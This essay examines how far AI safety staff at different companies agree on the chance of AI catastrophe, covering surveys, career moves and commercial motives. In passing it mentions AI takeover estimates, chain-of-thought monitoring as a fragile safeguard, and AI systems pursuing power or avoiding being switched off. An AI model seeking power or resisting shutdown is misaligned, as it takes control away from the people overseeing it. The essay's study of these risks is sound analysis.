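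A more recent example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper that about 40 researchers published in July 2025. They included Hubinger, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind, and Joshua Saxe of Meta. No xAI employee was an author, but Dan Hendrycks, who advised the company, was. The paper argues that reading a model's written reasoning is a valuable but fragile safeguard, for much the same reasons that Pachocki gave a year later. It asks developers to track how well they can monitor their models and to consider this when deciding how to train them. Two of the lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, worked outside the companies at the time, but later joined OpenAI and were among the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026.

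In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Competitors would probably not have run these tests, or published results favourable to each other, unless their safety teams shared some idea of what counts as bad behaviour.

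Shared methods don't require shared forecasts, however, any more than signatures on the same letter do.

Close contact also makes agreement between the companies weaker evidence about AI itself. Lambert writes that people at these companies, Anthropic above all, work with "religious energy" and have lost touch with how others see the technology. He thinks they overestimate recursive self-improvement, because AI is superhuman at mathematics and programming but weak at the intuition and creativity that research also needs, and because people will still have to make decisions about resources. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. If he is right, researchers who agree with each other may all be making the same mistake, though their statements would still be reliable evidence of what they believe.

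### How hard is alignment?

Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), set out his reasons in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, ten months before his post about extinction. He called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said that if he had to choose between the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, and those of a typical human, he would probably pick Claude's. But he remained "very worried" about later models.

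Hubinger used a scale by Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, on which alignment might turn out to be as hard as inventing the steam engine, landing on the Moon, or settling P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Success with today's models fits the steam engine case, since engineers improved that machine by trial and error. Hubinger argues that this success doesn't rule out the harder cases, because the hardest parts of alignment haven't arrived. Developers don't yet have to supervise systems that understand far more than they do. They have also only begun to train models on very long tasks, where gaining power may be a good way to succeed.

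Some safety staff expect the problem to be easier or failure to be less deadly. Shah told the research group AI Impacts in 2019, before he joined DeepMind, that he saw about a 90% chance of AI turning out safe even without extra effort from people worried about the long-term future, partly because he expected developers to notice problems and fix them as they went. That estimate is old, but his recent essay with Dragan on keeping models transparent is in the same spirit. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, argued in the 2025 essay *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence.

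Barak and Shah both signed the July letter anyway. This is consistent, because someone who thinks developers can fix problems as they appear has good reason to want enough time to fix them.

Christiano used to be closer to this group. Semafor describes him as having long believed that AI would improve fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He is a board member, not safety staff, but his change of mind matters for Shah's view because fixing problems as they appear works only if they appear slowly enough.

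Safety staff disagree mainly about whether experience with weaker models is a good guide to aligning stronger ones. Shah has been inclined to think it is, and Hubinger doubts it. Opinion on this doesn't divide neatly by employer, since Barak and Wolfe both work at OpenAI, and DeepMind employed both Shah and Turner until June. There are too few public statements to measure how much staff within each company disagree, but they seem to disagree at least as much as staff at different companies do.

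People who are equally frightened also disagree about what to do with their own careers. Coxon asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions". Hubinger agrees that the danger is real and still leads a team at Anthropic. Christiano responded to his fears by joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios. Marks said companies carry on because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible rivals. So working at an AI company doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects things to go well.

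### Optimistic compared with whom?

Safety staff do not look more optimistic than other AI researchers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The typical answer was 10% when the question specified that humans would lose control of advanced AI. Disaster through loss of control can't be more likely than disaster from any cause, so part of the difference must come from the wording or from who answered which question. Differences of a few percentage points between surveys therefore mean little.

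A better comparison is with safety leaders in general. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting of people who work on threats to humanity's future, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The mean is higher because nine people answered 70% or more. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

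Hubinger's "more than 10%" looks calm beside that median, as it did beside Amodei's 25%, but again he was answering a narrower question. The survey covers about 74 years and also counts a future in which people survive without control. Take an attendee who gave the median answer. Let s be the share of that 25% that falls within the next ten years, and e the share of those early disasters in which everyone dies. Then

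P(extinction within ten years) = 25% × s × e

If half of the risk falls in the next decade and half of those disasters would kill everyone, the estimate is about 6%. It reaches Hubinger's 10% only if the product of those two shares is at least 0.4, for example if they are 80% and 50%. The 80% figure isn't absurd, because the median attendee expected an even chance of AGI by 2033. But Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum, so he is probably at least as worried as the typical attendee.

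Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time, counting extinctions up to 300 years later. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction, slightly lower than Hubinger's 10% for the same question. Shlegeris's 35% sounds far more alarming because it includes takeovers that don't lead to extinction.

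The summit is an imperfect measure of agreement between companies, because the published results don't separate company employees from other attendees. People who attend a meeting about existential threats already take them seriously, as the organisers acknowledged, and one critic complained that the guests came disproportionately from a single school of thought. Attendees interpreted the question differently. One, for example, put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". The answers also predate the Hugging Face incident.

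In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 26% among those who said they worked at OpenAI and 70% among those who said they worked at his own institute, though only five people were in the latter group. He also sent the survey to DeepMind, but no respondent said they worked there. Anthropic, which was founded that year, was not on his list.

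## Do researchers choose employers by how dangerous they think AI is?

The gap between OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey could have arisen in three ways. People may choose or leave an employer because of what they already believe. Colleagues may change one another's beliefs once they work together. Or people at both places may hold similar beliefs but find it easier to voice worry at one than at the other.

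A single survey can't tell these apart, but following people through their careers could.

| | New recruits | Long-serving staff | People who change company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Differ between companies on their first day | Differ as much as recruits do, or more if dissenters quit | Held the new company's view before they moved |
| Influence | Start out alike everywhere | Differ more the longer they stay | Adopt the new company's view after they arrive |
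| Expression | Believe the same things everywhere, but soon learn what they can say | Differ in public and agree in anonymous surveys | Become louder or quieter without changing their minds |

Employers do some of the selecting. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had admitted they would be unhappy. The question tests whether candidates would give up money for safety, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. It may be a poor test of that willingness, since some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching and could learn the right answer.

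### Ten researchers and two companies

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90%. The two most worried refuse to work for any AI company. The next four join company A, and the four least worried join company B.

| Group | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten researchers | 1% to 90% | 23.3% |
| Staff of both companies | 1% to 30% | 10.4% |
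| Company A | 10, 10, 20, 30% | 17.5% |
| Company B | 1, 2, 5, 5% | 3.25% |

Company staff are less than half as worried about AI as the ten researchers overall, so an observer could fairly call them optimistic. But staff at A are, on average, more than five times as worried as staff at B. Staff can be more optimistic than outsiders and still choose between companies by how dangerous they think AI is, because deciding whether to work for an AI company is separate from deciding which one.

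If only the second choice changed, so that A hired the people at 1, 5, 5 and 30% and B hired those at 2, 10, 10 and 20%, the averages would be 10.25% and 10.5%. The companies would hardly differ, although the eight staff would be exactly as optimistic as before.

For companies of equal size, one measure of sorting is

share of disagreement between companies = variance of the company averages / variance of all staff estimates

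The share is 59% in the first arrangement and almost zero in the second. Nobody has collected the estimates needed to calculate it for the real companies. Safety staff who speak publicly seem to disagree with their colleagues at least as much as with staff at other companies, which suggests the real share is well below 59%.

If colleagues influence each other by simply converging on their company's average, each company becomes more uniform but the companies don't move further apart. For example, if everyone at A moved halfway towards A's average, the person at 30% would fall to 23.75% and the two at 10% would rise to 13.75%, but the average would still be 17.5%. Influence can create a gap where none existed only if some people's opinions count for more than others', as a founder's might.

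### Why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI

Anthropic's founding in 2021 looks like a clear case of researchers choosing where to work based on their beliefs about AI risk. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

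Dario Amodei attributes his departure from OpenAI more to distrust than to disagreements about safety. In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he says the safety disagreements alone were "not sufficient to leave", and that he left because of dishonesty and a feeling that people's values weren't what they claimed. He gave a similar explanation in an earlier interview in The Decoder, saying that although he led the GPT-3 project, others above him made the important decisions about governance, safety studies and releases.

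A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima also describes more ordinary grievances about power and credit. When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Greg Brockman. Those terms concern control of the company more than the danger of AI. But in his last weeks he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with AI's dangers. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

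I think this move was about governance. Altman had been warning about superhuman AI since 2015, so he and Amodei may not have differed much about the risk, but they did differ about who should be in charge of it. The danger made that disagreement more serious, because a dishonest boss is a bigger problem at a company whose product might kill people.

### Four people who moved, and why

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 is a clearer case of a researcher changing employers over risk. He led OpenAI's alignment work, complained publicly that safety had lost out to products, and joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of research. He held these views before he arrived at Anthropic, as we would expect if researchers choose employers by how dangerous they think AI is.

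John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move three months later for different reasons. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support alignment research. About six months later he left Anthropic for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, because he found the opportunity compelling. A count of staff moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would include both Leike and Schulman without showing that only Leike left in protest.

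Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 because he wanted to pursue his alternative to language models, while Meta was prioritizing them. He thinks the chance of extinction from AI is close to zero, so his exit probably raised the average level of worry among Meta's senior researchers without changing anyone's mind.

Paul Christiano's career fits least well with the idea that researchers choose employers by how dangerous they think AI is. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit where he could do more theoretical work. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, even though by then he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that he joined because OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion", and that joining was neither an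 endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He also kept his job as a government adviser, so he gave up less independence than an employee would.

Leike's departure and Christiano's return were the two moves mainly about risk, and they went in opposite directions. Both men thought AI was dangerous, and their choices seem to have depended on whether they expected their presence at OpenAI to make it less so. Two researchers with the same p(doom) could therefore choose different employers, so p(doom) would only weakly predict where researchers work, even if they all chose employers for safety reasons.

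People's stated reasons are incomplete. Until 2024, OpenAI's standard exit agreement restricted criticism of the company, and Christiano has confirmed that he signed it. A polite departure from OpenAI in those years is therefore weak evidence that the person had no complaint.

### Those who leave altogether

The two most worried researchers in the invented example have real counterparts. Jacob Coxon left the industry, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Exits like these make company staff more optimistic on average. News reports of exits understate this effect because they miss worried graduates who never apply to AI companies.

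Some experienced safety researchers move in the opposite direction. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI, left Thinking Machines in July and was soon reported to be returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) attributes her departure from the start-up to her health and a wish for a more focused job.

### What an insider stops noticing

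There is less evidence that companies change their employees' beliefs, because hardly anyone records what they believe before and after joining. Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left after about two years and later published a letter to former teammates. He was startled by how much his outlook had changed after he left, according to 新智元's *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), and no longer felt sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better.

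Zarkesh describes an unspoken rule at Anthropic that staff should think as badly as possible of rivals, especially OpenAI. Anyone who believes rivals are reckless can see getting ahead of them as a public service. He says Anthropic first debated whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to keep up with the frontier without advancing it, and now considers recursive self-improvement worth pursuing. He joined in October 2024, so his knowledge of the earliest stage is presumably second-hand.

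This is one person's recollection, and people who quit have a reason to revise their opinion of their former employer. Still, it suggests that colleagues may influence how staff see their employer more than how dangerous staff think AI is. Zarkesh complained that Anthropic's staff had persuaded themselves to race while remaining worried.

### Where staff go, and how long they stay

Data on staff moves cover many more people but don't show why they moved. Fortune (2025), citing figures from the investment firm SignalFire, reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

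Those ratios may not show that researchers prefer the company that talks most about danger. SignalFire (2025) cautioned that some of the movement from DeepMind to Anthropic was to be expected, since Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team to recruit from. DeepMind also kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did, despite saying far less about catastrophe.

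*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's popularity is compatible with researchers choosing employers by their beliefs about risk, because worried leavers could have chosen Anthropic and unworried ones Meta.

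The reasons that five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan were large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Zeki's researchers added that stricter publication rules may have put off academics. None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk. Axios found a wider mix across the industry, including access to computing power, influence over what a company builds and "ideological differences".

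Zeki's growth figures also help to test influence, which needs time to work. If a company's staff grows by a fraction g each year and nobody leaves, then

median time at the company = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years

Research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. The formula gives median tenures of nine months, one year and almost three years, respectively. Departures would shorten all three, DeepMind's the most. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports that the investor Paul Kedrosky also arrived at roughly nine months for Anthropic, based on its age and rapid growth.

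About half of Anthropic's researchers have had less than nine months to absorb their colleagues' views, so gradual changes of mind can't be the main reason its employees signed the July 2026 letter at three times OpenAI's rate. Better explanations are that people already worried about AI choose to work at Anthropic, and that employees there are more willing to voice their worries. However, a new recruit surrounded by worried people might change their mind within weeks.

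Rapid growth may also be weakening selection at Anthropic. A source told Axios that Amodei has privately expressed concern that new staff are coming for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, employees who joined in 2021 should be more worried about AI than those who joined in 2026. But the same pattern could arise from influence, since the earlier employees have spent longer among worried colleagues. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a record of what each year's recruits believed when they joined.

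Safety teams probably differ less from one another in their views of AI's danger than whole companies do, because they recruit from the same small pool. One attendee at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for the companies. Fellows from the same programme may be working for competing companies a year later.

### Do worried researchers simply know more?

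A rival explanation is that people worry more once they know the main ideas in AI safety, wherever they work. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers. About 10% (111 people) replied. Of these, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

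Many respondents knew little about the field. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

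The first of these relationships is weak. Its correlation is −0.23, which means that about 5% of the variation in one answer is associated with the other. It is also unclear which causes which, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

Field's survey included an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence only against the idea that a good summary would quickly persuade sceptics, because five minutes of reading can't show how years on a safety team would affect someone's views.

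Familiarity could help explain why safety researchers worry more than other people in AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for industry staff. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers responded.

Familiarity with safety arguments is a much less promising explanation for differences between companies' safety teams, whose members all know these arguments well. People can also know the arguments and reject them, as LeCun has in his long public dispute with those who worry about AI risk. Across whole companies, familiarity may play a part in who gets hired. Anthropic drew most of its early staff from the safety community, so it hired people who already knew the arguments and had mostly found them convincing. Field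 grouped respondents by type of work, not by employer, and the survey included too few people from industry (about fourteen) to compare companies.

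## Do commercial interests explain what each company says?

A chief executive who warns that AI could kill everyone is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes three versions of the suspicion that AI companies issue warnings for profit, and calls all three "clearly false". Another suspicion is that some companies play down the danger for profit. Each of these suspicions predicts something different about who speaks, when and to whom.

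| Suspicion | Who should speak | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product | Everyone who profits from AI, including chipmakers | Before launches and share sales | Customers and investors |
| Warnings distract from present harms | Companies facing criticism for those harms | When a scandal breaks | The press and the public |
| Warnings invite rules that shut out rivals | Companies that could easily meet the rules | When legislators are drafting them | Governments |
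| Reassurance protects a company that is behind or relies on open models | Companies that limits would hurt most | When governments are considering limits | Governments and customers |

### Who warns and who reassures

In *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (Obsolete, December 2024), Garrison Lovely compared the claim that companies talk about extinction to advertise AI with what technology executives had said. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. Most heads of large technology companies played down the risk, although their companies were also benefiting greatly from the AI boom. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models,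 compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, so if talk of extinction sold AI, Huang had more to gain from it than almost anyone.

The need to raise money could still explain why some companies warn more than others, since a young company that is losing money has to persuade investors that its technology will change the world, while Nvidia can point to its sales. It explains the timing of the warnings less well, because they often weren't strongest when companies were raising money. Altman sounded calmest in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI raised tens of billions of dollars. Lovely thinks the leaders were sincere from the start and toned down their warnings as investors, lawyers and regulators put pressure on their growing companies.

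If the warnings were advertising, the companies would probably also exaggerate what their products can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. For the most part, only company leaders had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Professional forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. So there was a little hype about capabilities, but the leaders could still be wrong about danger even where they were right about capabilities.

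### Do people with nothing to sell worry as much?

Alexander first argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He also reports that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

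The survey is part of a series that Katja Grace has led four times since 2016, as she says in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the previous round, in which 2,778 researchers took part in October 2023. The 1,321 people who estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing" the same outcome gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

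The typical estimate seems to have at least doubled in a year, but some of the increase may come from question wording, which made as large a difference in the 2022 survey.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Organisers put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction before it started, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%, but those people had chosen to attend. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely than others to take part in their survey, which helps address this problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to framing questions around extinction at all.

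The survey doesn't establish that outsiders are as concerned as company staff, because it doesn't compare the two groups. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" probably makes him more worried than an academic who answers 10% to this broader question. But Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the two groups being equally worried. If companies had invented the danger to sell products, few academics would have taken it seriously in mid-2022, before ChatGPT made the companies' warnings famous. Yet the median answer in that year's survey was already 5%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

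Alexander also points to the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have no AI company to promote, warn of catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, who runs one, is unworried. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people warned of catastrophe to promote their companies. But three people are too few to prove much, and Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

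People who risked money to speak are better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His refusal shows that he is sincere, but people who quit over the danger are bound to be more worried than most of their colleagues.

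### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is stronger, because a leader can't have invented a belief to promote a company that didn't exist yet. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long discussion of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped to make them cooperate.

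That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested to executives that OpenAI could help avert a "catastrophic" race by building a coalition of AI laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body modelled on NATO. Amodei's 2026 plan for pacing is similar. So he was interested in coordination years before Anthropic was founded and became the leader in the field.

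Altman and Elon Musk also warned of catastrophic risk before they founded AI companies. Early warnings show that a leader held the belief before founding the company, but commercial interests may still affect how often the leader mentions it.

Amodei's record suggests that commercial interests might explain what companies say. In October 2023, according to Lovely, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. In November 2024 he told an interviewer that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down". He gave 25% again in 2025, then called for a slowdown in 2026. He says the models changed, which could explain why his advice reversed when his estimate had barely moved, but a growing company's need to reassure investors and customers could also explain his tone in 2024.

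Mark Zuckerberg is harder to test in this way because he has run a large company since before the debate began. In 2014 he invited Musk to dinner to persuade him that his warnings made little sense. The journalist Cade Metz, whom Lovely quotes, writes that Zuckerberg didn't want policymakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. In 2016 Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid and argued that people had invented aeroplanes first and worked on flight safety afterwards. His scepticism therefore predates Meta's struggle to catch up in language models, but he had an interest in avoiding regulation from the start.

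### Would the plots work?

Alexander's third argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". Telling people that a product might kill them is a risky way to sell it, and it gives governments a reason to ban it. But companies adopt foolish strategies, and this one is less foolish if the company also says it is more careful than its rivals. A bank choosing an AI supplier might well prefer the company that talks most about safety.

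Two serious commentators defend the view that talk of catastrophic risk is a distraction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that p(doom) figures aren't based on data and draw attention away from what is really happening. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside present dangers, such as military systems already used to kill people. The AP article, which ABC News carried, also lists data centres, surveillance and hacking incidents as subjects the companies might prefer to avoid.

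Hacking doesn't fit the idea that warnings about catastrophic risk are meant to distract people from other subjects, because Amodei built his September case for slowing down largely on the Hugging Face incident. The rest of those subjects could still get less coverage, even if nobody intends it, because newspapers have limited space. Researchers could test this by counting articles.

Experts seem able to worry about both present and future risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 of them in three rounds in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for 18 of 24 risks. A catastrophe could mean, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is a far lower bar than extinction. Assuming practical precautions, five risks remained above 10%. These included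 dangerous AI capabilities and weapons, but also environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

The evidence that companies support regulation to shut out rivals is mixed. Companies with that aim should have welcomed California's SB 1047, which Obsolete calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Amodei's November proposals would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so they would do little to keep small start-ups out. They could still hurt large rivals. A company that has already paid for testing and outside evaluators loses little when the law makes its rivals pay for them too.

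### A sincere leader with something to gain

Karpf (2026) makes a version of this charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, though he believes that Amodei means what he says. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." He also points out that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

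Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he argues, they will eventually apply for jobs like theirs. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from investors with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

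Alexander's three arguments don't refute this objection, since a sincere person can still design a system that is too easy on their own company. Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because two months later Amodei asked for a law under which the government or licensed outsiders could block releases and training. That proposal answers part of the objection, but any law that relies on private evaluators still has to specify who pays them.

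The Associated Press suggested that the companies issuing warnings could gain influence before the midterm elections and money from share listings. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had used Jacob Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI said that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

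The timing of Amodei's first essay on pacing doesn't show whether commercial interests motivated it. The essay came out about two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, but also less than two months after the Hugging Face incident. His conduct after the listing suggests that the warnings weren't a pitch to investors. He could have softened them once the shares had sold, but he published a more detailed plan eleven days later and delayed training Anthropic's next model. Anthropic still had a reason to support its share price after the listing, but delaying a product would be an expensive way to do so.

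### Two letters in five days

Two open letters in July 2026 gave companies a chance to take sides. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, defends open AI models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The US government was considering a ban on Chinese models, many of which are open. The letter admits that open models carry "real and distinct risks" because nobody can recall them after release, but it argues that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The employee letter asking for tools to pace development followed on 28 July.

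The commercial explanation closely fits the original signers of the open-weights letter. They were Nvidia and 24 other companies, including chipmakers, cloud operators and software firms (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). None sold access to a closed frontier model, and most stood to gain if good models became cheap. The explanation fit less well as more companies signed. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft posted a longer list that included OpenAI, and Google joined too. By early August, 235 companies had signed (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

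| Company | Open-weights letter | Employee letter | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Endorsed it | Leading with closed models, preparing to sell shares |
| OpenAI | Signed after the launch | Endorsed it | Close behind with closed models, also planning a listing |
| Google | Signed after the launch | No endorsement reported | Sells closed models alongside many other products |
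| Meta | Signed | No endorsement reported | Catching up, long a supporter of open models |
| xAI | Signed through its owner, SpaceX | No endorsement reported | Rebuilding after most of its founders left |

Anthropic and Meta took the sides you would expect from their commercial interests. Three days after the open-weights letter, Anthropic said it had "never advocated for a ban" on open models, but it wanted action against rivals that train their models on answers from Anthropic's models. That practice, called distillation, costs Anthropic money, and the letter defends legitimate uses of distillation.

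OpenAI's position is harder to explain. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* describes Altman as trying to take both sides. Supporting both letters is consistent if open models stay well behind the frontier, since the employee letter is about pacing the frontier. Supporting both is much less consistent if open models catch up, because nobody can slow down or recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Axios reported that the Chinese open model Kimi K3 had just reached frontier-level performance. OpenAI may have wanted to please as many people as possible, and signing either letter had little downside for it.

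### Which came first?

Commercial interest can explain almost any position on a slowdown after the fact, so finding a commercial motive for a company's position is only weak evidence that the motive produced it. A leading company might want a slowdown to preserve its lead, and a company that is behind might want one to gain time to catch up. Critics could attribute the second motive to Musk, who signed a call for a pause in 2023 while starting xAI.

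Bayes' rule shows what kind of evidence would help. Suppose one explanation is that belief drives a leader's statements and the other is that interest does. Then

odds of belief after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if belief drives them) / P(evidence if interest drives them)

Amodei's record from 2017 is better evidence of his motives than his essays from 2026, as two examples with invented figures illustrate. Suppose a leader whose company is ahead would be 80% likely to call for a slowdown, whether out of worry about the risk or out of commercial calculation. The call would not be evidence of either motive. Now suppose an employee with no company of their own would be 30% likely to propose coordination between rivals if worried, and 3% likely if calculating. The proposal would multiply the odds that the employee was worried by ten.

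A company's commercial interests can also fit its beliefs because the beliefs shaped the business. Someone who thinks powerful models are dangerous in the wrong hands will tend to build a company that sells access to closed models, while someone who fears concentrated power will tend to give models away.

Commercial interests can also shape what leaders sincerely believe, because people find it easier to believe things that suit them. Coxon says executives express more fear in private than in the press, and an employee of one AI company told Lovely that the founders' concern was "usually" genuine. Both remarks are evidence against deliberate marketing, but leaders who had deceived themselves would also sound sincere in private.

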